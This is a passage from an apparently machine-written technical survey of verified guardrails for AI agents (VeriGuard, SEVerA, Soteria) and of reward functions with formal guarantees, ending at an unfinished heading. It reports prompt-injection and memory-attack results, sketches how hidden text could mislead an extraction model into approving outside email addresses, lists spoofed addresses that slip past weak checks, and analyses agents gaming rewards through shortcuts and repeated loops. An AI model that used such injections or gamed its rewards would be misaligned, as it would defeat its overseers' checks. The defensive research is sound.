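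VeriGuard tests the effect of its steps by adding them one at a time. The generated check alone cut the average attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and the rate had already fallen to 0% before the proof was added. The benchmark therefore gives no evidence that the proof stops additional attacks. It is also a poor test of a proof, because a limited set of attacks is unlikely to trigger rare errors.

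VeriGuard's measured advantage over the guardrail is in task success, the share of the original tasks that the agent completes while under attack.

| Model | No defence | Unverified guardrail | VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Two of the guardrail's averages appear to be too low. Its published results for the four kinds of attack average 46.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 49.1% with GPT-4.1. Using those figures, VeriGuard's lead is about 17 and 8 points instead of 23 and 12.

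Two further benchmarks test access rules. On EICU-AC, an agent answers questions about intensive-care patients and must refuse any that need data the user's role does not permit. VeriGuard made no errors. On Mind2Web-SC, the rules forbid certain users from certain web activities. VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of the forbidden actions, but 5% to 9% of its denials were mistaken. AGrail, an unverified guardrail, caught 98% of the forbidden actions, and 1% of its denials were mistaken. A proof that the code meets its contract doesn't prevent mistaken denials if the contract misstates the rule or the code receives the wrong arguments.

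### Blocking, halting and re-planning

After denying an action, the system has to determine what the agent may do next. Miculicich and colleagues compared five ways of handling a denial, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on Agent Security Bench.

| Response to a denied action | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Halt only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
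| Ask the agent to re-plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Re-plan and halt the call | 0% | 63.3% |

One action can include several tool calls, some of them harmless, so halting a single call disrupts the agent's work less than blocking the whole action. The agent gets no result from the halted call and has to decide how to continue. With re-planning, VeriGuard sends the agent an explanation of which rule it broke and a request for a new plan. When re-planning is used alone, the agent sometimes carries out an unsafe action anyway. Combining re-planning with halting gives the agent the explanation and also stops the call.

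Task success differed by 25 points between the blocking response and the combination, which is more than VeriGuard's lead over the guardrail. We therefore can't credit that lead to the verified code unless we know that the guardrail used the same response. Re-planning may also help with ordinary mistakes. The agent with VeriGuard completed 69.0% of its tasks under memory attacks, while the unprotected agent completed only 57.5% without any attack.

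Blocking single actions can leave an agent with few useful actions. In a study described by Dantas and colleagues, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that carry out transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest certainty rating.

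### The unproved step from text to arguments

In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's prompt, output and any available context, then fills in the arguments to the verified code, which never receives the agent's action directly. Miculicich and colleagues use a model for this because the agent's data may be free text, which fixed code handles poorly.

Let p be the check, d the arguments it receives, A the agent's action and f the model that turns A into arguments. Nagini can prove a statement about the arguments:

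$$\forall d:\;\; p(d) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; d \text{ complies with the rule}$$

The user needs a statement about the action:

$$\forall A:\;\; p(f(A)) = \text{allow} \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ complies with the rule}$$

This follows from the proof only if A complies whenever f(A) does. Nobody has proved this condition for a language model, and the proof about p does not cover errors in f's output.

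An example in VeriGuard's own prompts shows how this could go wrong. The task is to email `alex@example.com` and "Dona Jhonson", whose address is not given, yet the sample output lists `dona@example.com`. If the agent then looked up Dona and found an address at another company, the check would already have approved the invented one. The example is there to illustrate the format, not to report a real failure, but a model could easily make the same guess.

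The extraction model is also open to attack, because it may read text that an attacker wrote. The attacker could hide an instruction in that text which falsely says that an outside address belongs to a colleague. The 0% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench is weak evidence that the system would resist attacks designed specifically to mislead this model.

Often the step doesn't need a model. For example, an email tool call usually has separate fields for the recipients, so ordinary code can copy them into the check. A model is necessary only for facts that appear in free text, such as whether a customer has agreed to a refund. A builder should list those facts separately, because the proof doesn't cover them.

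### SEVerA: model calls with a verified fallback

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, accept that model outputs are unreliable and put each model call inside a wrapper with its own contract. A language model acts as a planner and writes the whole agent as a program in Dafny, the language with a built-in verifier. The wrapper runs as follows:

1. It builds a prompt and asks the model for an output.
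2. It evaluates the contract on that output and returns the output if the contract holds.
3. Otherwise it adds the failed conditions to the prompt and tries again, up to five times in all.
4. If every attempt fails, it runs a fallback program that Dafny has proved always meets the contract.

In one example, a neural network must output a number between l and u. If its output y is outside the range, the fallback returns min(max(y, l), u), which is always within the range. In another, a model adds annotations to a Dafny program, and the contract forbids any change to the program itself. The fallback returns the program unchanged.

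Every output has therefore either been checked directly against the contract or come from the verified fallback. The contract holds whatever the model does, so Dafny can use it to prove that the complete agent meets the user's specification. The proof remains valid if someone later fine-tunes the model. The fallback plays the same role as the safe controller in a filter for a physical system.

The wrapper must be able to evaluate the contract on a single output, so the contract can't contain "for all" or "there is". A fallback that meets the contract must also exist for every permitted input. The proof depends on the user's descriptions of library functions and on Dafny's translator, which converts the verified program into Python.

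For tool use, the contract uses Agent-C, an existing checker that decides whether the next tool call obeys the rules, given the calls so far. SEVerA thus proves that every tool call passes Agent-C, but the user must make sure that Agent-C has the right rules.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, with the small model Qwen3-8B. On the airline tasks, the unprotected model passed 13.2% and broke a rule in 68.4% of conversations. Agent-C by itself removed all the violations and raised the pass rate to 39.4%. SEVerA also had no violations and passed 52.6%. When the planner wrote the agents without the specification, they passed 44.7% but broke a rule in 25.5% of conversations. On the retail tasks, SEVerA passed 53.6% and Agent-C 42.2%, again with no violations.

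Agent-C also had no violations, so SEVerA's measured benefit, like VeriGuard's, is in task success. The airline percentages are consistent with a test set of 38 tasks, so SEVerA's lead over Agent-C there would be only about five tasks. The fallback, which is safe but rarely useful, produced the final output in 21.6% of the airline tasks and 15.6% of the retail tasks. Used alone, it passed 5.4% of the airline tasks and 5.2% of the retail tasks.

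Banerjee and colleagues tested fine-tuning on mathematical word problems rather than on τ²-bench, whose long conversations would have made training too expensive. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the word problems from 53.2% to 66.0% with no violations. They also note that their specifications don't limit model calls, tokens or time. An agent could therefore meet its specification and still cost a lot to run.

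### Soteria: verified plans and a monitor

Many business rules concern the order of several calls. An airline may require, for example, that an agent confirm that a customer has not yet flown any part of a trip before it cancels the reservation. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write such rules as formulas over the list of calls:

$$\forall c:\text{Cancel}\;\; \exists c':\text{NoFlown}\;\; (c' \prec c \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true})$$

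Every call c that cancels a reservation must come after a call c′ that checked the same reservation and returned "true". The symbol ≺ means "happened before".

A language model drafts these formulas from the company's written rules and the tool descriptions. People then compare the formulas with the rules clause by clause and add any that are missing. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

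Before the agent acts, a model writes a plan as a graph of tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to follow. Dafny then tries to prove three properties: every call meets its tool's precondition, the plan can't get stuck, and every path through it obeys all the rules. One sample plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it less than 24 hours ago, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because no path checks whether any flight segment has already been flown. The error goes back to the model, which has up to eight attempts to repair the plan.

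Long plans are harder to prove correct, so Soteria stores verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. Dafny verified 65 of 68 plans with these sub-plans and 38 of 60 without them.

The agent sees the verified plan as a flowchart of the remaining steps but may depart from it. A monitor therefore adds each proposed call to the record of earlier calls, evaluates the formulas on that record, and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The monitor needs no solver, because every value in the record is known. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the steps in the plan.

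Blocking actions can't enforce a rule that requires the agent to do something. For example, one benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. If the agent doesn't, the monitor can only report the omission at the end. The proof about the plan covers this rule, as long as the agent follows the plan.

He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks and recorded no violations with Soteria. This mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the monitor enforces the same formulas they used to count violations. They corrected some formulas and added others while auditing the results, which suggests that a few hours of careful work can still leave gaps.

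A task counts as successful only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria succeeded on 88.0% of the airline tasks in τ²-bench and 90.4% of the retail tasks. The best of four alternatives reached 56.0% and 46.5%. On a third benchmark, with long tasks involving files and terminals, Soteria succeeded on 18.6% and the best alternative on 11.6%. With no guardrail, the same model completed 30.2% of these tasks, counting those where it broke a rule.

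He et al. also measured what each part of Soteria contributes, using two smaller models on the 50 airline tasks. Each row adds one part to the row above.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan without proof | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Add proof of the plan | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Add sub-plans | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
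| Add monitor | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

The monitor removed all the violations and accounts for most of the rise in success. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 62% of the tasks both before and after He and colleagues added the monitor, but the earlier 62% included 24 percentage points of tasks in which the agent broke a rule. Proving the plan added one successful task with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Gemini 3 Flash.

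A verified plan may still help an agent recover after the monitor blocks a call, but the table doesn't isolate this effect. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, a monitor that works without a plan. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria succeeded on an average of 50.8% of the airline tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria had only three attempts at each plan in these runs, so it may have done worse than usual. AgentSpec averaged 4.4 violations per run and Soteria none.

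Planning also costs money. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents with no guardrail, because Soteria writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On the file and terminal tasks, which need only one plan, Soteria cost 43 cents instead of 97.

The proof assumes that the tools behave as their contracts describe. If a tool returns a result that breaks its contract, Soteria stops the task because the proof may no longer apply. Plans can't contain cycles, and Dafny may fail to finish a proof in time. The guarantee also depends on how strict the formulas are. Soteria's rules for email require a subject, a body and a recipient that contains "@", so they allow an agent to email any address.

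### A worked check: no email outside the company

Suppose that all of a company's addresses end in `@example.com`. The policy check receives the list R of recipients and returns "allow" or "deny". Its precondition is that R is a list of text strings. Its postcondition is

$$\text{allow}(R) \iff |R| > 0 \;\wedge\; \forall r \in R:\; \text{Inside}(r)$$

where Inside(r) means that r contains exactly one "@" and that the text after it is `example.com`.

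The double arrow means that the check must allow an email if every recipient is inside the company, and must not allow it otherwise. The first requirement rules out a check that denies everything.

The condition |R| > 0 guards against an extraction error. If the step that fills in the arguments misses all the recipients, R is empty, and "every recipient is inside the company" is true because there are no recipients to violate it. Without this condition, the check would then allow the email.

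A counterexample loop might find the test for a single address in four rounds:

| Round | Candidate test | Counterexample that it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains `example.com` | `eve@example.com.attacker.net` |
| 2 | Ends with `example.com` | `eve@notexample.com` |
| 3 | Ends with `@example.com` | `eve@attacker.net,bob@example.com` |
| 4 | Ends with `@example.com` and contains exactly one "@" | None exists |

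The counterexample in round 3 is a string that contains two addresses, and a mail program might send the message to both. The proof in round 4 is short. If a string has only one "@" and ends with `@example.com`, that "@" must be the one in the ending, so the text after it is `example.com`. Conversely, any string that satisfies Inside(r) passes the test.

The complete check goes through the list one address at a time, so the verifier needs the loop invariant that, after i addresses, the answer so far is "allow" exactly when the first i have all passed.

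"All inputs" here means every list of strings, of any length and with any characters, including strings an attacker has designed to look like company addresses. The check is slightly too strict because it denies `bob@Example.com`, although mail systems ignore capitals in the domain. Converting the address to lower case in both the code and the contract fixes this.

If a language model fills in R, the proof covers only the list that the model returns. For the proof to cover every call to send_email, ordinary code should fill in R by copying the recipients from every field that can hold them, including CC and BCC, and the mail tool must send the message to exactly those addresses. If the code omits the BCC field, the proof is still valid, but the agent can use that field to send any message to an outsider.

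The contract also treats an address as a string, although `staff@example.com` may be a mailing list with members outside the company. The check runs only on calls to `send_email`, so an agent with a calendar tool could put the same text in an invitation to an outside guest.

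## Synthesising reward functions with guarantees

A reward function returns a number and can't block an action. Training turns many such numbers into behaviour, so a proof about the function's code applies only indirectly to what the agent does. For a reward function described as "verified", the proof may cover single rewards, the total over a whole run, or the behaviour that earns the highest total.

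### Three claims about one reward function

Suppose an agent on a grid moves one cell per step or stands still. The code returns 10 when the agent reaches the goal, which ends the run, −P when it enters a forbidden cell, and 0 otherwise. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by 0.9^t. This factor of 0.9, the discount, makes later rewards count for less. A shortcut enters the forbidden cell at step 1 and reaches the goal at step 2, so it returns

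$$0.9^2 \times 10 - 0.9P = 8.1 - 0.9P$$

The weakest claim is a **transition guarantee**, which says that every transition into a forbidden cell scores lower than every other transition. Using only the reward code, the verifier looks for one forbidden and one permitted transition that break this rule. This check can find bugs. For example, if someone marks the goal cell as forbidden by mistake and the code adds the two rewards, entering that cell with P = 3 scores 7, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. But once the code is right, any P above 0 passes, even P = 0.01, for which the shortcut still returns 8.09.

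A **trajectory guarantee** requires every trajectory that enters a forbidden cell to return less than every trajectory from the same start that avoids it. The verifier also needs an environment model, because it searches for two sequences of moves that the grid allows. With five actions there are about 244 million sequences of 12 steps, so a solver treats the moves as unknowns instead of listing every sequence. Here a short argument proves the guarantee for trajectories of every length. An agent that first enters a forbidden cell at step k can reach the goal at step k + 1 at the earliest, so its return is at most 0.9^k × (9 − P). A safe trajectory returns at least 0, so the guarantee holds if P is above 9.

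A **policy guarantee** states that no optimal policy ever enters a forbidden cell. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. For a finite model, the verifier doesn't have to list the policies. It computes the best return from every state, marks each action that achieves it, and checks whether the marked actions can lead from a start to a forbidden cell. The penalty this requires depends on the best safe alternative:

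| Safe alternative from this start | Its return | P must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| A route of 5 steps | 5.90 | 2.44 |
| A route of 12 steps | 2.82 | 5.86 |
| No route, so the agent stands still | 0 | 9 |

With P = 3, the shortcut returns 5.40. An engineer who checks only the first start will find the optimal policy safe, but the agent takes the shortcut from the other two, so a guarantee for every input has to cover every start from which the agent may run. A counterexample loop that always proposes the smallest whole-number penalty sufficient for the starts found so far would raise P from 3 to 6 and then to 10 as the verifier returned the second and third starts.

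In this example, the trajectory guarantee requires a higher P than the policy guarantee at the first two starts, but the policy guarantee can require more when outcomes are random. Suppose the shortcut only runs along the edge of the forbidden cell, and the agent slips into it 10% of the time. The expected return is then 8.1 − 0.09P, so all three thresholds for the policy guarantee are ten times as high, at 24.4, 58.6 and 90. With P = 10, every unsafe trajectory still returns less than every safe one, yet from all three starts the optimal policy takes the shortcut, which has an expected return of 7.2. The trajectory guarantee therefore doesn't stop an agent from taking a risk that raises its expected return, but the policy guarantee does.

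### How large the penalty has to be

Engineers usually choose such penalties by trial and error. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic systems in which failure ends the run. They proved that there is always a finite penalty that makes every optimal controller safe wherever failure is avoidable. Such a controller is also the best of all the safe ones, and any larger penalty has the same effect. However, they note that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

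The penalty also has to allow for delay. A car may be doomed for several seconds before it crashes, and it can collect rewards all the while. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats this case. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the discount is γ, and an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. The best the agent can hope for after an unsafe action is H steps at r_max followed by −C for ever. The worst it can expect from staying safe is r_min for ever. The safe choice is better if

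$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.9, C has to exceed about 1.9 if H is 10, and about 193 if H is 50. An engineer who doesn't know how early a failure becomes unavoidable can't tell how large C has to be.

For environments with chance, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty meant to work for every task in a given environment. Their setting has no discount, and both goals and unsafe states end the run. The reward for entering an unsafe state has to be below

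$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

Here D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C now measures, from 0 to 1, how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. In the paper's example, the agent loses 1 unit of reward per step, the goal is two steps away and a pit is one step away. Falling into the pit is the quickest way to stop losing reward, so the penalty for it must be more than 2, as the formula gives. If chance reduces C to 0.1, the required penalty grows at least tenfold, as with the slippery shortcut.

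Nangue Tasse and colleagues also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe for every task. This is too strong, because a smaller penalty is enough for a task where the safe route loses little reward. Also, taken literally, their definition makes C equal 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe, and the formula then gives no value. In practice, their program estimates the penalty during training from the lowest and highest values the agent has predicted so far, instead of computing D or C. This needs no environment model, but the theorem doesn't cover the estimate.

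Massiani and colleagues warn that making the penalty P very large can lead to poor exploration and numerical problems. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that, on a small grid with a lava cell, small penalties left more failures and large ones made training take longer.

### Sketches with constraints on the holes

A real task usually needs more than one reward and one penalty. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li (2021) let an engineer write the reward function as a program sketch, with holes for the numbers. In one task, an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The five holes in the sketch are the rewards for reaching the goal, unlocking the door, closing it, picking up the key and dropping it. The program can also check what happened earlier in the run, such as whether the agent has already unlocked the door.

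The engineer adds constraints on the holes. One is that no event scores higher than reaching the goal. Another is that the reward for picking up an unused key and the penalty for dropping it must add up to 0 or less. Without this second constraint, picking up the key could score 1 and dropping it −0.5. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that picks up and drops the key forever would then earn 2.61. It would earn only 2.57 by picking up the key once and reaching a goal worth 10 at step 17, leaving aside the reward for the door. This happens even though each reward looks sensible on its own. The constraint removes the gain from repeating the loop, and although it concerns whole trajectories, a solver can check it by adding two numbers.

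Many values for the holes satisfy the constraints, so Zhou and Li fit them to an expert's demonstrations. A neural network proposes values. A second network is trained to distinguish the expert's runs from runs that would score highly under the candidate reward, and the first adjusts its proposals until the second can no longer distinguish them. Meanwhile, an agent trains on the current best reward. Ten demonstrations were enough in each of the three tasks, and in two of them one worked about as well. The fitted rewards also worked in larger versions of the same tasks, in one case with nine rooms instead of two.

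During fitting, proposed values that break a constraint only add a penalty to the training loss, so the method doesn't guarantee that the final values satisfy the constraints. An engineer can easily check whether they do by substituting them into the inequalities or giving them to a solver.

Zhou and Li acknowledge that satisfying the constraints is not enough to make a reward useful. They tested randomly chosen values that meet the constraints. On the key-and-door task, these rewards trained agents faster than the default reward, which pays only at the goal, but more slowly than the fitted values. On a task with several rooms, the random values did worse than the default. On the hardest task, performance with the random values rose at first and then tended to fall. Zhou and Li tested only three random choices per task, but the results show that a reward may satisfy a set of reasonable inequalities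 and still train agents poorly.

### Learning a reward from counterexamples

In the key-and-door task, the engineer knows which events matter. Apprenticeship learning needs less prior knowledge because it infers the reward from an expert's behaviour and then trains a policy on it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, and the learner has to find the weights. But experts seldom demonstrate failures, so the demonstrations may contain no sign of danger.

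A reward inferred from safe demonstrations can still produce an unsafe policy. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) shows this on a grid of 64 cells, where 20% of moves go in a random direction. Zhou and Li inferred a reward from 10,000 demonstrations that all reached the goal without entering the unsafe region, but it scored unsafe cells the same as unremarkable ones. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering that region within 64 steps, compared with 24.6% for the expert's own policy.

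The remedy is a counterexample loop that uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, as the verifier. PRISM takes a finite model of the environment and a policy, and computes the probability of an event. The specification limits that probability, for example to 20% within 64 steps. Because the limit applies to the total probability of all unsafe trajectories, a counterexample is a set of unsafe trajectories whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. For example, three trajectories with probabilities of 9%, 7% and 6% together refute a limit of 20%.

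The learner then looks for new weights ω. Let μ_E be the expert's average feature totals, μ_π and μ_σ those of two safe policies found so far, and μ_c those of a counterexample. The learner solves

$$\max_{\omega}\; \min_{\pi,\,\sigma,\,c}\;\; \omega \cdot \big[\, k\,(\mu_E - \mu_\pi) + (1-k)\,(\mu_\sigma - \mu_c) \,\big]$$

The first term pulls the next policy towards the expert, and the second pushes it away from the counterexamples. When k = 1, the learner only imitates the expert. Each failed check lowers k, and each passed check resets it to 1. The loop stops when a safe policy is close enough to the expert or when k has almost reached its lower limit. It then returns the safe policy closest to the expert.

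On the grid, the loop found a policy with a 19.0% risk when the limit was 20%, and one with a 4.2% risk when the limit was 5%. Zhou and Li also tested it on a cart that balances a pole for up to 200 steps. A run is unsafe if the pole leans more than 20° while the cart is too far to the same side.

| Permitted risk | Risk computed by PRISM | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (imitation alone) | 49.1% | 165 |
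| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The step counts come from the simulator, but the risks come from a finite model that Zhou and Li built from sampled data. The guarantee holds only as far as this model is accurate.

Zhou and Li prove that the loop ends with a policy that meets the specification and is at least as close to the expert as the one it started from. The user has to supply that first safe policy, which may be as simple as staying in the first cell, and in the worst case the loop returns it unchanged. The theorem covers the returned policy in the model, but not the safety of optimising the inferred reward, so someone who uses the weights to train a new agent in a different environment has no guarantee.

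### A reward for exactly the acceptable policies

An engineer may prefer to start from the desired behaviour and derive a reward that produces it. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm that does this for finite environments. Given the environment model, the discount and a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm either returns a reward function under which exactly these policies are optimal or reports that none exists.

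It relies on the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

The weight ρ_π(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times policy π takes action a in state s. The weights don't depend on the reward, so the algorithm can compute them first and treat the rewards as unknowns. The shortcut's return of 8.1 − 0.9P is a sum of rewards multiplied by their weights, which are 0.81 and 0.9.

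Every requirement on the policies becomes a linear condition on the rewards. All acceptable policies must have the same return, and any other policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action must return at least ε less. A linear-programming solver finds the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above 0, those rewards meet every requirement. Otherwise, no reward function does. This takes polynomial time in the size of the environment and the list of policies, but the list can be too long for the method to be practical, since 100 states with four actions each allow 4^100 policies, or about 10^60.

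A Markov reward, which scores each step without reference to the others, often cannot make every acceptable policy optimal and no others. Abel and colleagues consider an agent that should always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. If a reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then left and right are both optimal moves in every cell that both policies visit, so a policy that mixes them is optimal too. A Markov reward cannot rule out this mixing because the rule links choices in different cells. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a handful of states, they found some sets with no matching reward under nearly all the conditions they tried. The share of such sets tended to be larger when the acceptable policies differed more from each other.

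Some of these failures are harmless. One example requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) compares policies by their outcomes, which are the same for these two. The linked choices are a real limit, because a single number per step is not enough to express them. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses such an example and studies rewards made up of several numbers.

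Safety often requires only that no unsafe policy is optimal, not that all safe policies are equally good. Abel and colleagues also analyse a looser condition than an exact match, in which acceptable policies may differ in return as long as each has a higher return than every unacceptable one. More sets of policies can be expressed under this condition. It is still stricter than the policy guarantee, which allows a safe policy that performs poorly to score below an unsafe one.

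The algorithm requires the environment as input. Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. Raising P to 10 solved this problem for the three starts on the grid without slipping, but for some tasks no value will solve it. The algorithm can take a finite list of environments and search for one reward that works in all of them.

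### Rewards with memory

A Markov reward also can't express a rule about the order of events unless the state records past events. For example, Soteria enforces an airline rule that the agent must check a booking before cancelling it. Without a record of the check, a cancellation gets the same reward whether or not the agent checked first. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that keeps this record. It updates its state in response to events and returns a reward at each transition. The agent observes both the machine's state and the environment's.

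For the grid, the machine needs two states, "clean" and "violated". It starts in "clean" and moves permanently to "violated" when the agent enters a forbidden cell. The goal gives a reward of 10 only in "clean", so the shortcut returns −0.9P, which is below the safe return from all three starts for any P above 0. Memory removes the need to calculate the penalty because the agent can no longer offset it with the goal reward. However, if the agent enters the forbidden cell on only 10% of its trips along the shortcut, the shortcut still returns 7.29 on average before any penalty, compared with 5.90 for the safe route, so P has to exceed about 15 even from the first start.

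An engineer can write such a rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, and then compile the formula into a machine. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package while always avoiding collisions. If the compiler is correct, the machine classifies every trajectory exactly as the formula does.

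The difficulty is in learning from such rewards. Delgrange reports that learning with ordinary LTL objectives is intractable in general. This is largely because these objectives can require a condition to hold forever. Suppose each crossing of a corridor has a collision risk of either zero or one in a million. After 10,000 crossings without a collision, a robot can't tell which risk it faces. But if it uses the corridor forever, it will never collide in the first case and is certain to collide in the second. No finite amount of experience is enough to determine which case holds without further assumptions about the environment.

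Some methods use reward machines to make the problem learnable, but Delgrange notes that these machines can become extremely large, which makes them hard to verify. He recommends a logic in which later events count for less. Agents can learn near-optimal policies for it from limited data, because events in the far future hardly affect the score. This is also a weakness in a safety specification, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a collision at step 100 has less than 0.003% of the weight of an immediate one.

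Compiled rewards can also be too sparse to learn from. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, Zhou and Li point out that many logic-based methods reward only the final transitions of the machine. If the agent rarely triggers these by chance, it gets almost no guidance.

### Shaping terms from control proofs

Engineers often add extra rewards, called shaping terms, to guide the agent before it reaches the goal. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes deriving these terms from safety proofs. A theorem prover first establishes when each action is safe, as in the control envelopes described earlier. A tool then turns the proved condition into a formula that measures how far an action is from violating that condition.

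For the car that brakes at 5 m/s², the margin for holding speed for another second is

$$m = d - \left(v + \frac{v^2}{10}\right)$$

At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, m is −10. The car hasn't hit anything, but it will if it holds its speed. With a penalty for negative margins, the agent is therefore penalised before the crash and can learn without crashing.

The proof covers the formula for m, but not the effect of adding m to a reward. A car parked 100 metres from the obstacle has a margin of 100 and would receive that margin as reward every second for doing nothing. Counting only negative margins avoids this, but the penalty must then be large enough to outweigh the gain from an unsafe action, which is the same problem as choosing P.

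One form of shaping never changes which policies are optimal. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to s′, where Φ is any bounded function of the state that is 0 at the end of a run. Over a whole run almost all of these terms cancel, and what remains depends only on the starting state. The margin for braking at once, d − v²/10, depends only on the state and could serve as Φ while the car is driving. Because the optimal policies stay the same, this shaping can speed up training without affecting a policy guarantee, but it can't repair a reward whose optimal policy is unsafe.

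Mitsch also suggests using proofs that a system reaches its goal. Such a proof often contains a function that measures progress, and the agent could earn a reward for making progress faster than the proof requires. The paper sketches a framework and reports no experiments.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as easily as a policy check. For a transition guarantee, the language model writes the code and a verifier such as Nagini checks it against a contract, as with any short program. The language model shouldn't be the only author of that contract, for the same reasons that applied to VeriGuard. Trajectory and policy guarantees also need an environment model, which a language model may have to write too.

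Delgrange proposes a loop for this case. When an agent meets an unfamiliar situation, a language model writes a formal task description and a small model of the environment in PRISM's language. A verifier checks the environment model against the task description and returns counterexamples, and the language model revises both. The agent then plans or trains in the verified model, collects new observations and repeats the process. In the warehouse, a blocked corridor would trigger such a revision. Delgrange presents the loop as a research agenda and doesn't test it. Because the language model writes both the task description and the environment model, only the new observations can reveal an error that the two share.

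Delgrange also suggests rewarding the language model itself whenever the verifier accepts its programs, which would reward it for finding specifications that are easy to satisfy.

### Optimal policies and trained policies

A policy guarantee covers only the policies with the highest possible return, not the policy with fairly high return that training produces. The theory mostly sets this difference aside. Abel and colleagues explicitly ignore the effect of reward on the learning process, and Massiani and colleagues leave approximation errors to other work. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* separates outer alignment (specifying the right goal) from inner alignment (whether the trained system actually pursues it). It states that the theory of rewards doesn't help with inner alignment, which may be the bigger problem.

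A trained policy can be close to optimal and still be unsafe. On the grid without slipping, with P = 10 and the start that has a 5-step safe route, the safe route returns 5.90 and the shortcut returns −0.90. An agent that takes the shortcut in one run out of 100 loses only 0.07 on average, or about 1.2% of the best return. Most engineers would regard such an agent as fully trained. Raising the penalty only partly solves this. With P = 1,000, an agent that stays within 2% of the best return can take the shortcut at the first step in fewer than one run in 7,000. But the discount shrinks penalties that come late. If an agent spends one run out of 60 standing still for 100 steps and then entering the forbidden cell, it loses only about 1.7% of the best return on average, almost all of it because it misses the goal in those runs. No finite penalty rules out violations altogether, because a rare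 enough violation always lowers the average return by less than 2%.

The agent may also never find the optimal policy. Suppose only one sequence of moves safely reaches the goal from the start with the 12-step route. An agent that acts at random has a one in 244 million chance of finding it at the first attempt. If it has already learned that the shortcut is penalised, it will probably settle for standing still, which is safe but useless. Larger penalties make this more likely. The agent may also have to enter the forbidden cell many times during training to learn the penalty, and a guarantee about optimal policies doesn't limit those violations.

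A neural network policy has to generalise to states that it rarely or never encountered in training. Even a correct reward function may not affect the policy's behaviour in those states, because the agent received few or no rewards there.

In a small environment, an agent can learn the behaviour its reward was designed to produce, because it can visit every state often enough to learn the value of each action there. Abel and colleagues used their algorithm to design a reward for a grid of 12 cells, one of which contained a fire. An agent that stored a separate value for each state and action quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the agent's final policy was slightly further from the acceptable ones on average, because that reward makes slightly different policies optimal.

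For larger systems, an engineer can verify the trained policy itself. Zhou and Li's *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* does this with PRISM at every round, although the largest grid it reports has 4,096 states. Mitsch's framework checks the trained network against the proved safety conditions and uses a runtime filter in the regions where the network fails the check. The engineer has to repeat the check after each retraining because the policy has changed, whereas a proof about a filter that works with any controller remains valid.

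## What a synthesiser does with an incomplete specification

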